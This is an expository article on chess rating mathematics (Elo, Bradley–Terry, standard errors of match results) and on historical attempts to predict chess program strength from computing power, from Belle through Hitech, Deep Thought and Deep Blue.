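# Computing Power, Chess Strength and the Reliability of Ratings at the Top of the Scale

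## How ratings measure strength and how programs turn speed into strength

A chess program looks ahead through possible continuations of the game, and a faster computer lets it examine more of them in the time it has for a move. Since the late 1970s, computer chess researchers have tried to predict how much playing strength the extra speed adds, measured in the rating points that chess federations use to rank human players. Later researchers applied the same idea to neural networks trained on small board games and, more loosely, to language models.

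Designers used the human rating scale because their early aim was to beat people. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, recalls that the chess master David Levy bet in 1968 that no computer would defeat him in a match by 1978. Levy's rating of 2380 gave designers a level to aim at. They had few chances to test a machine against strong humans, so they had to forecast its rating. Such a forecast needs a curve that links computing power to rating and a rating scale that means the same thing at the top as in the middle.

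### Expected score and the update rule

An Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo, is a number fitted to game results so that the difference between two players' numbers predicts the score between them. A win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. The expected score is the share of the points that a player should take from an opponent. For a player who stands x rating points above the opponent it is

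E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

and for the weaker player x is negative. An expected score of 0.75 leaves the number of draws open: 75 wins and 25 losses in 100 games fit it as well as 50 wins and 50 draws.

The formula above, which statisticians call logistic, is one of two curves in use. The other comes from Elo's *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978), which assumes that a player's performances follow a bell-shaped normal distribution around an average, with a standard deviation of 200 points, and computes a table from that assumption. According to Regan, the United States Chess Federation (USCF, now US Chess) began with the normal curve and later switched to the logistic one. The International Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), still prints Elo's table in its regulations.

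| Rating difference | Expected score, formula | Expected score, printed table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.640 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.760 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.909 | 0.92 |
| 800 | 0.990 | 1.00 |

For rating gaps of up to 200 points, the choice of curve makes no practical difference. At 800 points, the logistic formula gives the weaker player an expected score of one point in 100 games, while the normal curve gives about a quarter of a point. Two programs that differ greatly in speed can easily be that far apart in rating.

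The 400 in the rating formula comes from rounding. The University at Buffalo course notes *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) explain that American players already treated 200 points as the width of one class of players, and that a one-class advantage was supposed to bring 75 per cent of the points. An expected score of exactly 75 per cent requires an exponent of log10 3, or about 0.477. Rounding this to one half, or 200/400, gives an expected score of 0.7597. The notes credit Elo with this step, but his book builds on the normal curve, so their account is more useful as an explanation of the formula than as a history of it.

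The formula also has no term for colour. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, which draws on a database of about 2.1 million games, puts White's advantage at about 35 rating points, so in a fair match each player has White equally often.

After an event, a federation moves each player's rating by the update rule:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

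Elo gives the example of the grandmaster Lajos Portisch, who entered a 1975 tournament at Wijk aan Zee with a rating of 2635. His expected score from the table was 9.66 points in 15 games. He scored 10.5, and with K = 10 he gained 8.4 rating points. K can be set higher to make the rating follow recent results more closely, or lower to keep it steadier. FIDE sets K at 40 for newcomers, 20 for most players below 2400 and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. *The US Chess Rating system* (Glickman and Doan, 2025) gives K as 800 divided by the sum of the games in the current event and the "effective" number of earlier games behind the rating. For a player who plays four games in an event, K is 80 with six effective games and just under 15 with fifty.

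A low K makes a rating change slowly. An older edition of the FIDE handbook estimates that at K = 10 a rating turns over in about 75 games. The rule also produces very unequal gains and losses when the players' ratings are far apart. In an example from ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, a grandmaster rated 2650 meets a player rated 1900. The printed table puts the grandmaster's expected score at 100 per cent, so with K = 10 the grandmaster gains nothing for a win, loses 5 points for a draw and loses 10 for a loss. Under the logistic formula, a win would add 0.13 points.

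### Bradley–Terry strength, anchors and pools

Statisticians write the same model in another form, without logarithms. Give each player a positive number γ, the player's strength, and let the expected score be one's own strength divided by the sum of both:

E = γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂)

This is the Bradley–Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) traces it to a 1928 paper by Zermelo, which Bradley and Terry did not know about when they rediscovered the model in 1952. A rating R corresponds to a strength γ = 10^(R/400). Dividing the top and bottom of γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂) by γ₁ gives 1/(1 + γ₂/γ₁), which equals 1/(1 + 10^(−(R₁ − R₂)/400)), the expected-score formula. An Elo rating is therefore a rescaled logarithm of a Bradley–Terry strength, R = 400 × log10 γ, as Neumann and Gros (2022) put it in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*.

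Every 400 rating points multiply strength by ten, so doubling strength is worth 400 × log10 2, or about 120 rating points. A player twice as strong as another scores two thirds of the points in games between them.

The model assumes that strength ratios multiply. If A is twice as strong as B, and B is three times as strong as C, then A must be six times as strong as C. In rating points, the gaps of 120 and 191 add up to 311. Real players may not fit this rule, because a program's style can work well against B and fail against C, and a single number per player can't represent that difference.

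A researcher who has the full record of games can use a computer to fit all the strengths at once instead of updating ratings event by event. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, describes the classic procedure for games without draws. It starts with any set of strengths. For each player, it divides the number of games against each opponent by the sum of the two players' strengths, then adds up the results. The player's new strength is their number of wins divided by that total. The process repeats until the strengths stop changing, at which point each player's expected number of wins equals the actual number. If one player beats another 75 to 25, starting strengths of 1 and 1 become 1.5 and 0.5 after one round and then stay the same. This 3 to 1 ratio corresponds to a difference of 191 rating points.

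Multiplying every strength by the same number, or adding 1000 points to every rating, does not change any prediction. As Elo wrote, "It is only differences on the scale that have real significance." Someone therefore has to choose the level of the scale. Elo kept 2000 as the mark of a strong club player because American players were used to it. The anchor of a scale is the player or average whose rating is fixed to set that level.

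A rating pool is a set of players linked by games with one another, and ratings are comparable only within it. Hunter gives the exact condition, which goes back to a 1957 paper by Ford: for every way of dividing the players into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other. If the groups never played each other, the data hold no information on how they compare. If one group won every game between them, doubling the strength of every player in that group makes the recorded results more probable, and so does doubling it again, so no finite set of ratings fits best. This happens when a program wins every game in its pool.

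Federations use formulas to convert ratings between separate pools of players. For players rated above 2000 by FIDE, Glickman and Doan multiply the FIDE rating by 1.02 and add 20, so 2500 becomes 2570 on the US scale. A machine's rating should therefore be given with the name of its scale.

### Landmarks on the human scale

Regan lists the usual benchmarks on the FIDE rating scale. Players call anyone above 2200 a master. FIDE requires 2400 to become an International Master and 2500 to become a grandmaster, and strong grandmasters are rated 2600 or higher. Bobby Fischer peaked at 2785. Garry Kasparov was the first to pass 2800 and reached 2851, and Magnus Carlsen, as world champion, reached 2882 in May 2014. When Regan wrote, eleven people had ever passed 2800, and the ratings of computer players ranged far above 3000.

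Under the formula, a grandmaster rated 2500 should score about 85 points in 100 games against a master rated 2200, and a champion rated 2850 should score about 88 against that grandmaster. A strong club player rated 2000 should score less than one point in 100 games against the champion. Human results have differed enough from these predictions that FIDE compressed its rating scale in March 2024, according to FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025).

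### How far a match can be trusted

A match is a sample, so its result depends partly on luck. Suppose two programs play n games without draws, and the stronger one's true expected score per game is p. Each game is then like the toss of a biased coin, and the standard error of the observed score, its typical distance from p, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 games between equal programs, the standard error is 0.05, or five games.

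To turn an error in score into an error in rating, solve the expected-score formula for the rating difference: x = 400 × log10(p/(1 − p)). The slope of this curve is 173.7/(p(1 − p)) rating points per unit of score. The constant is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation, ICCF (2025), uses it in its own rating formulae. Multiplying slope by error gives

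standard error in rating points = 173.7 / √(n × p(1 − p))

Over 100 games with no draws, the standard error of the estimated rating difference is 173.7/5, or about 35 points, if the players are evenly matched. It rises to 41 points if the true difference is 200 points, 60 if it is 400, and about 175 if the stronger player's expected score is 99 per cent.

The rating error grows in a lopsided match, even though the score itself becomes more certain, because the curve is so flat there that one game is worth many rating points. Elo notes that the error, counted in games, is largest when the chances are even. Over 100 games, the standard error is five games at an even score but only one at 99 per cent. A result of 98 to 2 means a difference of 676 points, and 99 to 1 means 798. A result of 100 to 0 gives no finite difference, and a player whose true expected score is 99 per cent will produce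 it in more than a third of 100-game matches. FIDE's table lists a perfect score "notionally" as 800 points.

More games reduce the error, but a match with a 99 per cent score needs about 2,500 games to reach the 35-point precision of an even 100-game match. Placing intermediate opponents between the two players improves precision only slightly. Splitting the same 100 games into four matches of 25, each between players 200 points apart, and adding the four measured differences still gives a standard error of about 163 points. However, the chain nearly always gives a finite rating difference, which the direct match often cannot.

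Measuring small differences between evenly matched programs also takes many games. To test whether doubling a program's thinking time adds 60 points, with a standard error of 6, a researcher would need a direct match of about 3,450 games. If the researcher instead rates the two versions separately, with a standard error of 35 points each, the standard error of the difference is 49 points, nearly as large as the effect.

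Elo's own reliability table, which uses a different method, gives 28.3 points for 100 games, and he asked for at least 30 games before trusting a rating. Human players and their opponents vary from day to day, and Elo compared measuring their strength to finding the position of a cork on choppy water with a metre stick that is itself waving in the wind. Machine testers mostly avoid this problem because a program left unaltered on the same computer keeps its strength. But a program may repeat its moves, and a hundred copies of one game provide no more information than a single game, so testers start from varied openings. Draws also affect the calculation, which is why *Fishtest Mathematics*, a paper on testing the free chess program Stockfish, gives thresholds in a "normalized" form of Elo.

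### Plies, nodes and the cost of looking further

A program chooses its move by searching through legal moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those. One move by one side is a ply, the usual unit of search depth, and each position the program examines is a node. At the chosen depth, the program applies an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number, usually in hundredths of a pawn. In Regan's description, a knight or bishop counts 300 to 350 and a rook about 500, with corrections for such things as mobility, weak pawns and king safety. The program then works back from these numbers to the present position, assuming that each side always picks the move that is best for itself, a method called minimax. A typical position has between 30 and 40 legal moves, so with 35 at every turn, a search six plies deep ends in about 1.8 billion positions. Alpha-beta pruning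 removes most of them without changing the result. For example, if the program has found a move worth 3 and then finds a reply that limits a second move to 2, the second move cannot be the best, so the program skips the remaining replies to it.

Programs search in rounds, first to a depth of one ply, then two, then three, and each round takes several times as much work as the last. This multiple is the effective branching factor. Regan computes it either as the ratio of nodes in successive rounds or, for a deep search of d plies, as the d-th root of the number of nodes. At its best, alpha-beta reduces the work to roughly the square root of the full tree, which lowers the factor from 35 to about 6. A table of positions already searched saves more work, since different orders of moves often lead to the same position. Programs reduce the factor further by searching unpromising moves less deeply.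 Unlike alpha-beta, this can cause the program to miss the right move, but programmers accept the risk so that the program can search deeper elsewhere.

The effective branching factor, b, links the two ways in which researchers report how strength grows. Some give the rating points gained per extra ply. Others give the gain per doubling, the points a program gains when its computing power or thinking time doubles. One ply costs b times the work, which is log2 b doublings, so

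gain per ply = gain per doubling × log2 b

If each doubling of computing adds 60 points, an extra ply adds 155 points when b = 6, because it takes 2.58 doublings, but only 60 points when b = 2, because it takes one. A newer program may therefore gain less per ply than an older one only because each ply requires less computing. Depth is also an imprecise unit, because programs follow captures, checks and other forcing lines beyond the nominal depth, so two programs that both report ten plies may have searched very different trees.

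If the gain per doubling stays constant, ratings plotted against the logarithm of computing power form a straight line. Neumann and Gros point out that such a line is equivalent to a power law, in which Bradley–Terry strength grows as computing power raised to a fixed exponent. Doubling strength adds 120 points, so the exponent is the gain per doubling of computing power divided by 120. At 60 points per doubling, the exponent is one half, and doubling a program's strength takes four times the computing power. For chess programs, the relevant kind of diminishing returns is a gain per doubling that shrinks as computing power grows, which bends the line downwards.

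The doubling also needs to be defined, because twice the thinking time on one computer doubles the work a program can do, while twice the number of processors usually does not. Regan notes that chess programs get less than the full benefit from extra cores. A curve drawn against the number of processors can therefore flatten even where one drawn against thinking time would stay straight.

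## Belle: the first measured link between computing power and rating

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, and his colleague Joe Condon designed and built Belle at Bell Laboratories in 1977. According to the catalogue entry for the Computer History Museum's *Thompson, Ken oral history* (2005), Belle was a dedicated chess-playing machine connected to a minicomputer. It had started in the early 1970s as an ordinary program that searched about 200 positions a second. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, special-purpose circuits eventually handled move generation, position evaluation and the table of positions already searched, and the machine presented at a conference in 1981 searched about 160,000 positions a second.

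Belle searched by brute force, examining every legal move down to the chosen depth instead of only a few promising ones. Extra speed therefore added depth at a fairly regular rate. The rise from 200 to 160,000 positions a second is a factor of 800, or 9.6 doublings. If each further ply multiplies the work by 5.5, the figure Condon and Thompson used, that increase in speed adds almost four plies.

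Thompson recalled in the 2005 interview that Belle searched eight full plies "easily", and he put its rating at "probably 2300". He added that he had never worked for rating, since one can raise a rating by studying opponents and setting traps in the openings. Other estimates are lower. Regan reports that Danny Kopec and Ivan Bratko, who tested people and programs on the same 24 positions, rated Belle at 2150. Regan's own method estimates an intrinsic performance rating from the quality of a player's moves instead of from results. It gives Belle 2180 for its games at the 1983 US Open, with a two-standard-error margin of 300 points either way. Belle therefore played at about master strength, but its rating is uncertain by at least 100 points.

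### Newborn's rule

Researchers had begun to relate computing power to rating before Belle played itself. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, traces the earliest attempts to independent work that James Gillogly and Monty Newborn published in 1978. Gillogly drew a "technology curve" of playing strength against machine power on a logarithmic scale. Newborn counted the positions that several programs each searched in three minutes, the average time for a tournament move, and compared the counts with the programs' tournament ratings.

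Newborn's comparison led to the rule of thumb that doubling the speed of a brute-force program adds 100 rating points. In Bradley–Terry terms, this means strength grows as computing power to the power 0.83.

In their chapter on Belle in the second edition of *Chess Skill in Man and Machine* (1983), Condon and Thompson restated the rule in plies. They assumed a branching factor of 5.5, so one more ply takes log2 5.5, or 2.46, doublings. At 100 points per doubling, the extra ply is worth 246 points, which they rounded to 250.

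The rule's weakness is that Newborn compared different programs, and the ones on faster computers may also have been better written. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2006), he said that when programmers adopted iterative deepening, which searches in successively deeper rounds, their programs rose from weak class A, a little above 1800 on the American scale, to almost master level within a year or two. This change in software added some 300 to 400 points. If the teams with the fastest machines were also the first to adopt such ideas, part of the 100 points per doubling is due to better software.

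### Belle against itself

Thompson removed this difficulty by playing Belle against itself. The two sides shared an evaluation function and a search method and differed only in search depth, so the score measured how much depth helped that program. Newborn describes two such experiments in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997) and dates both to the late 1970s. Thompson published the first in a two-page paper in 1982 and the second in the 1983 chapter with Condon.

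In the 1982 experiment, a version of Belle that searched P plies played 20 games against a version that searched P + 1. Newborn gives the range of P as 3 to 8, which would make six matches and 120 games, with the last match between depths 8 and 9. Heinz counts 100 games between versions at depths 3 to 8, which makes five matches. Most likely, the versions searched 3 to 8 plies, and Newborn's wording implies one match too many.

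The 1983 experiment was a round robin in which every version from depth 4 to depth 9 played every other version 20 times, for a total of 15 pairings and 300 games. The two accounts agree on this.

Newborn reports two of the 1982 scores. Depth 4 scored 16 out of 20 against depth 3 (80 per cent), and depth 5 scored 14.5 out of 20 against depth 4 (72.5 per cent). The table converts these scores to rating differences with the expected-score formula and gives the standard error for a match without draws.

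| Match | Deeper side's score | Rating difference | Standard error | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 4 against depth 3 | 16 / 20 | 241 | 97 | about 50 to 430 |
| Depth 5 against depth 4 | 14.5 / 20 | 168 | 87 | about 0 to 340 |

Draws would narrow these ranges somewhat. The half point in the second score means that match had at least one draw. With five draws, the standard error would fall from 87 to 72 points, but the range would still be very wide.

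The measured gain fell from 241 points to 168 with one more ply, but this drop of 72 points has a standard error of about 130. The results are therefore consistent with the two steps being worth the same, or even with the second being worth more.

The average over a whole experiment is more reliable. Heinz puts it at 246 points per ply for the 1982 matches and 217 for the 1983 ones. Five matches of 20 games, each with an error of nearly 100 points, give an average with an error of about 44. The 1982 figure is thus consistent with Newborn's rule. It also equals the 246 points that a branching factor of 5.5 implies, but with an error of 44 points, the exact agreement is luck. It is more interesting that the two methods gave results of similar size here, because Newborn's number came from tournaments against all kinds of opponents and Thompson's from a program playing itself. As Heinz notes,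 researchers had not settled how far rating differences from self-play carry over to other opponents.

Later programs showed much the same gain at these depths. In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) reported that a chess program searching one ply deeper than its opponent scored roughly 80 per cent, which again corresponds to a rating advantage of about 240 points.

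### Where the line bent

Published accounts disagree about where Belle's rating stopped rising linearly with search depth. Condon and Thompson wrote that the rule of 250 points per ply held from depth 4 to depth 6, the range Newborn had observed in existing programs, and that at greater depths "ratings do not grow as fast as predicted". They left any larger conclusion to the reader. Heinz sees a slight hint of diminishing returns from depth 6 onwards. Regan reports a steady gain of about 200 points per ply in the 1982 experiment and a falling gain beyond depth 7 in its successor. Newborn locates the change by rating instead of depth, at ratings above 2000, and contrasts Belle's curve with another in his book that is almost straight up to about 2500.

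Much of this disagreement disappears when the two experiments are treated separately, because the bend appears only in the 1983 round robin. If the five steps from depth 3 to depth 8 in the 1982 matches averaged 246 points and the first two were worth 241 and 168, the other three must have averaged about 274, so the gain at greater depths was, if anything, larger. Regan's 200 points per ply is a round figure for the 1982 matches, about one standard error below Heinz's 246.

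For that experiment, Condon and Thompson, like Heinz, report that the step from depth 6 to depth 7 was the first to fall short. Regan puts the bend one ply later. Newborn's figure of 2000 can be matched to a depth only if the rating of one version is known, because self-play yields only differences between ratings. If the eight-ply version was rated 2300, as Thompson remembered, then at 217 points per ply depth 7 is near 2080 and depth 6 near 1870, so 2000 falls between depths 6 and 7. If it was instead rated 2150, the figure from Kopec and Bratko, 2000 falls between depths 7 and 8, where Regan has the bend. The uncertainty about Belle's rating could therefore explain the whole difference between the accounts.

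It is harder to tell whether the gain really shrank. Condon and Thompson found the full 250-point gain over a range that includes the step from depth 4 to depth 5, but the same step had produced only 168 points in the earlier experiment. Two 20-game samples of the same quantity can easily differ that much by chance, and chance may also explain the smaller gains that Condon and Thompson saw at greater depths.

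The writer Gwern Branwen finds the reports of flattening suspicious for a different reason. He suspects that Thompson, who thought in points per ply and had little computing time to spare, mistook a logarithmic curve for a plateau. If each doubling of computing power adds 100 points, the first 100 points take one extra unit of computing, the next 100 take two and the next 100 take four, so a plot of rating against computing power itself seems to level off. Branwen would not be surprised if Belle had gone on improving at the old rate.

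This objection doesn't quite explain the graph. Condon and Thompson plotted rating against depth, and each ply multiplies the computing by a roughly constant factor, so the depth axis is already logarithmic in computing power. A constant gain per doubling would appear as a straight line. For the objection to hold, the branching factor would have to fall as the search went deeper. If it fell to 4, the gain per ply would drop from 250 points to 200 while the gain per doubling stayed at 100. This could have happened, since a table of positions already searched may save a larger share of the work in a deep search. Counts of the positions searched at each depth would show whether it did, but Thompson related rating only to depth.

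The number of games gives Branwen's suspicion better support. Heinz tests for constant returns by working out, for each match, the range of true scores that the result allows at 95 per cent confidence, and then checking whether any single value lies inside all the ranges. If none does, the gain cannot have been the same at every step. For the two known Belle matches, every value from about 90 to about 425 points per ply passes the test. Even this span should be wider, because Heinz warns that his ranges are too narrow when one side has scored 4 points or fewer, as depth 3 did.

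The 1983 round robin provided more information, since each version played 100 games and results against distant opponents also help to fix its rating. Fitting all six ratings at once, with neighbours about 217 points apart, leaves a standard error of 70 to 80 points on each step and about 110 on the difference between the first step and the last. A fall of 100 points in the gain per step would therefore lie within the error. A steady decline over all five steps would be easier to detect, so the 1983 results are some evidence of a bend, but Heinz judged them not statistically significant. After re-examining the published self-play experiments in *Self-Play Experiments Revisited* (2000), Heinz concluded that measuring diminishing returns with good confidence requires at least 1,000 games per program version. A rough calculation supports a number of that size. Distinguishing a gain of 250 points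 from one of 200 at two standard errors takes about 580 games in each of the two matches.

The 20-game samples are therefore too small to show whether Belle's gain was shrinking or constant. Heinz himself later found a shrinking gain in the commercial program Fritz 6, using more than 1,000 games per match, so Condon and Thompson may still have been right that Belle's gain was shrinking.

Newborn attributes the lack of deeper tests to the time Thompson would have needed to run them. Each additional ply multiplies the work by 5.5, so a move at depth 12 takes 166 times as long as a move at depth 9. Nobody else could repeat the experiment, because it depended on special hardware.

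Heinz describes a method that Newborn used in 1985 to study deeper searches with less work than self-play. Belle searched 447 positions from real games to depth 11, and Newborn recorded how often one more ply changed its choice of move. He assumed that the new move is usually better, so a falling rate of changes would mean a falling benefit from depth. His data agreed closely with the self-play results. The method does not require playing any games, but it does not measure how many rating points the changes are worth. When Newborn and Robert Hyatt repeated the experiment in 1997 with Hyatt's program Crafty, the rate stayed at about 15 to 17 per cent from depth 9 to depth 14. The gain in rating could still shrink if the moves found by a deeper search are only slightly better than the ones they replace.

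### Thompson's forecast

In the 2005 interview, Thompson remembered the curve as "asymptotic", meaning that it would approach a limit. But Belle was still on the steep part of the curve, where doubling its speed added 100 points, and he said that one could not tell "where it rolled over". A limit must exist because no player can do better than perfect play. Newborn makes the same point in his book and adds that the open question is how fast the curve approaches that limit.

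Thompson nevertheless used it in the early 1980s to forecast that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies would be world class, able to compete for the world title but perhaps not to win it. He based the forecast on what he called "really fake-y back of the envelope calculations".

In his forecast, Thompson evidently allowed for the gain per ply to shrink with depth, although his games could not establish that it would. A machine that started from 2300 at eight plies and gained 246 points for each further ply would pass Bobby Fischer's peak of 2785 at ten plies and reach about 3280 at 12 plies or 3530 at 13. To be only at champion level at 12 or 13 plies, it would have to gain about 100 to 120 points per ply, half the measured rate or less. Since each ply requires 5.5 times the speed, four or five more would require a machine 900 to 5,000 times as fast as Belle, searching roughly 150 million to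 800 million positions a second.

He came close. A chart that Regan cites puts Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, at 13 plies and a rating of 2700 to 2750.

The interviewer suggested to Thompson that ratings presumably become a little less accurate at the very top, and he answered "Yes, yes". He was agreeing to a leading question and gave no reasons, but an obvious one is that very few people are rated that high. This matters for his forecast because its target was the world champion's level. At 100 to 120 points per ply, an error of 100 points in that level changes the required depth by almost a full ply, and each extra ply requires 5.5 times the computing power.

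## Deep Thought and Deep Blue: two opposite forecasts

Around 1990, two rival teams at Carnegie Mellon University reached opposite conclusions on the question that Thompson had answered with a rough calculation. Hans Berliner, a former world champion in correspondence chess, worked on Hitech, a machine with 64 move-generating chips, one for each square, that searched about 120,000 positions a second. Four graduate students, Feng-hsiung Hsu, Thomas Anantharaman, Murray Campbell and Andreas Nowatzyk, built Deep Thought, which searched 750,000 a second. Berliner's team concluded, in a paper Campbell co-wrote, that extra search without extra chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in any foreseeable time. Hsu's team projected a rating of 3400 for its next machine in a paper that Campbell also co-wrote.

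### Berliner's case for knowledge

A program's knowledge is whatever its evaluation function takes into account. Berliner, Gordon Goetsch, Campbell and Carl Ebeling tried to separate knowledge from search in *Measuring the Performance Potential of Chess Programs*, which appeared in 1989 and again in 1990. They removed most of Hitech's knowledge to make a second program, Lotech, and ran both at every depth from 4 to 9 plies. Heinz counts 1,056 games, 16 in each match. That is the total for a full round robin, since two programs at six depths make 12 versions and 66 pairings.

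Hitech gained an average of 195 points per ply and Lotech 232. In the abstract, which Regan quotes, the team concluded that small increases in depth cannot overcome a certain gap in knowledge. They added that earlier projections had repeatedly overestimated what a program would gain.

The averages alone do not support such pessimism. In 1990 Hitech was rated 2413 on the USCF scale, where Kasparov's record rating was equivalent to about 2900. At 195 points per ply, 2.5 more plies would close that gap. If each ply takes six times the work, this would require a machine about 90 times as fast as Hitech, or some 10 million positions a second. Berliner's conclusion therefore also requires that either the gain per ply shrinks beyond nine plies or a program gains less against strong humans than against itself.

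The experiment offers little evidence that the gain shrinks. Heinz found possible signs of shrinking gains from depth 6 onwards, but no clear trend at greater depths and no statistical significance. In a 16-game match, a measured difference of 195 points has a standard error of about 100. Andreas Junghanns, who also ran experiments with deeper search, would draw no conclusions from the Hitech results. He objected in a Usenet discussion that one crucial result was an estimate and another looked like an anomaly.

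If Lotech's larger gain was real, it is evidence against Berliner's view. It would have cut Hitech's lead by 185 points over five plies, so enough extra depth could make up for missing knowledge. Junghanns also reported that programs with poorer knowledge benefit more from search. Robert Hyatt, the author of Crafty, recalled in the same discussion that Hitech had gained more than Lotech, but he did not have the paper at hand, and Heinz's averages contradict him.

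### How Hsu's team arrived at 3400

*A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) started from the nearly linear relation between search depth and rating known from the 1970s, which it put at about 200 points per ply. Each extra ply takes about six times as much computation, so this is about 77 points per doubling of computation.

The Deep Thought team planned to give its next machine 1,000 chips, each more than three times as fast as Deep Thought. Allowing for the losses of parallel search, it expected using 1,000 chips to add at least a 300-fold gain. Together, these gains would let the machine search about a billion positions a second, reaching 14 or 15 plies in most positions and 30 to 60 in forcing lines. Deep Thought already searched forcing lines further than others, using "singular extensions" that deepened the search wherever one side had only one good reply.

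The team did not print the arithmetic behind 3400, but it is easy to reconstruct. A billion is 1,333 times 750,000. That factor is slightly more than 6^4, which corresponds to four extra plies. At 200 points each, they add 800 points to Deep Thought's performance since August 1988, which had been a little above 2600, giving about 3400. The team made the forecast on the condition that "the observed relation between processing speed and playing strength holds".

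They also described 3400 as 500 points above Kasparov's record, which implies a record of 2900. Kasparov never had a FIDE rating that high, but Berliner (1990), in *Aegon Tournament 1990; Hitech best overall*, equated a FIDE performance of 2592 with about 2690 on the USCF scale, and a gap of that size turns a FIDE rating of 2800 into 2900. The forecast was therefore almost certainly in USCF points. Glickman and Doan's conversion formula, which dates from much later, would put it at about 3310 on the FIDE scale.

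Pierre Nolot, who commented on the article for a French magazine, objected that a machine rated 3400 would beat Kasparov by about 24 points to 1 in a 25-game match, yet the team spoke only of a serious challenge to the champion. Alliot (1990) translated his objection for Usenet readers in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*. Nolot used a gap of 600 points because he compared a USCF figure with Kasparov's FIDE rating, but his objection still holds with the corrected gap of 500, which predicts almost 24 points out of 25.

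Hsu replied that 3400 came from "simple minded extrapolation" and that the team had reservations about it. Apart from that figure, their forecast was more modest. They expected speed alone to produce a serious challenger, and further improvements to produce a winner, perhaps as soon as 1992. Kasparov told them that a machine searching a billion positions a second might defeat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!"

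### The argument over Hitech's rating

Berliner and Hsu had already argued about speed and knowledge on Usenet in May and June 1990. Berliner pointed out that Hitech had risen from 2150 in 1985 to 2413 without faster hardware. At 200 points per ply, a tenfold increase in speed would produce the same 263-point gain.

Hsu answered that 2413 was roughly what one would expect from Hitech's speed alone. Deep Thought was about six times as fast, an advantage of one ply, so at Hitech's speed it would have played at about 2400. Berliner then asked about commercial chess computers. They were at least ten times slower than Hitech, so speed alone should have put them at around 2100, but they were stronger than that. Hsu agreed that they had something besides speed, and estimated that the best commercial programs were 300 points stronger than the university machines would be at equal speed.

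Both men could be right about Hitech. Hsu's estimate used Deep Thought as the standard, and Deep Thought also had chess knowledge, with about 120 adjustable parameters in its evaluation function. Hitech may have begun well below the usual level for its speed and then caught up. Its rise shows that knowledge could add hundreds of points, but not whether a program with fixed knowledge would stop improving as it got faster.

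The mathematician Noam Elkies asked how strong the commercial programs would be if they ran at the speeds of the university machines, or at 1,000 times those speeds. He presumed that their 300-point lead would shrink, since otherwise they would already reach about 3000. The same doubt applies to the projection of 3400, which also assumed that a difference measured among weaker players would hold among much stronger ones.

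### The first high ratings

Sources disagree about which machine first passed 2200. The lecture slides *Chess and Informatics* name Hyatt's earlier program Cray Blitz, in 1981, followed soon after by Belle. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, names Belle, and the 1990 article dates Belle's success to 1983. Sources probably disagree in part because, according to Regan, the first ratings above 2200 were provisional, the USCF's term for ratings based on 25 or fewer games.

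In 1988 Hitech became the first machine with a recognised rating above 2400. That November Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen at Long Beach, California, and it later passed 2500. By the summer of 1990 its USCF rating was 2552. Regan calls this a grandmaster-level rating, but it corresponds to 2450–2480 on the FIDE scale, slightly below the 2500 that FIDE requires for the title. Hsu reports that Deep Thought performed above 2650 on the USCF scale over 25 consecutive games, for which the team won a prize.

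Even a rating estimated from 25 games between equal players has a standard error of about 70 points. Deep Thought's 50 per cent score against grandmasters came from only ten games, which gives a standard error of 110 points. Hitech scored 5 out of 6 at a tournament in the Netherlands in 1990, and Berliner presented its performance rating of 2592 as grandmaster class, but the standard error for that result is about 190 points.

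Machines could not easily collect more games. Berliner complained that only three or four important American tournaments were open to them. Regan estimates that the notable games between humans and computers under tournament conditions over 40 years number in the low hundreds, with at most a dozen for each major version of a machine. A rating based on twelve games has a standard error of about 100 points, which is too large to show whether a new version had gained 100 points or 200.

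### Deep Blue against Kasparov

Kasparov first played Deep Thought in October 1989. An experimental version with six processors searched more than two million positions a second and lost both games. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that Deep Thought's team had hoped for one draw at best. Hsu, Anantharaman and Campbell then moved to IBM, where Deep Thought's successor became Deep Blue.

In February 1996 Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov but lost the match 4 to 2. Three weeks later Horgan interviewed the team for *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* (1996). The manager, Chung-Jen Tan, said the machine looked at every move up to 12 plies ahead, and Campbell gave its speed as 100 million positions a second. Horgan asked what had become of the prediction of 3200, misquoting the original figure of 3400. Campbell replied that they had never made such a prediction and had qualified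 their words carefully. Tan said the team had aimed for a level of about 2800 in the match.

IBM heavily upgraded Deep Blue for a rematch in May 1997, and the machine won 3½ to 2½, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. It was the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a match at standard tournament speed.

Converting these scores into ratings requires Kasparov's rating. Horgan used a round 2800. The forum post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives him 2860 in 1997, which cannot be right, because his career peak was 2851. If Kasparov is rated 2800, Deep Blue performed at about 2680 in 1996 and 2860 in 1997. Each figure has a standard error of nearly 150 points, or somewhat less after accounting for draws. The 180-point improvement is smaller than its standard error of about 210, so the two scores are not enough to show that the 1997 machine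 was stronger.

The matches still allow a rough test of the rule behind the 3400 figure, though the result depends on whether one measures speed or depth. In 1996 Deep Blue searched 100 million positions a second, 133 times as many as Deep Thought. If each extra ply requires six times the speed, this should have added 2.7 plies and almost 550 rating points, giving Deep Blue a FIDE rating of about 3065. A player with that rating should score 4.9 points out of 6 against Kasparov, but Deep Blue scored 2, about three standard deviations lower.

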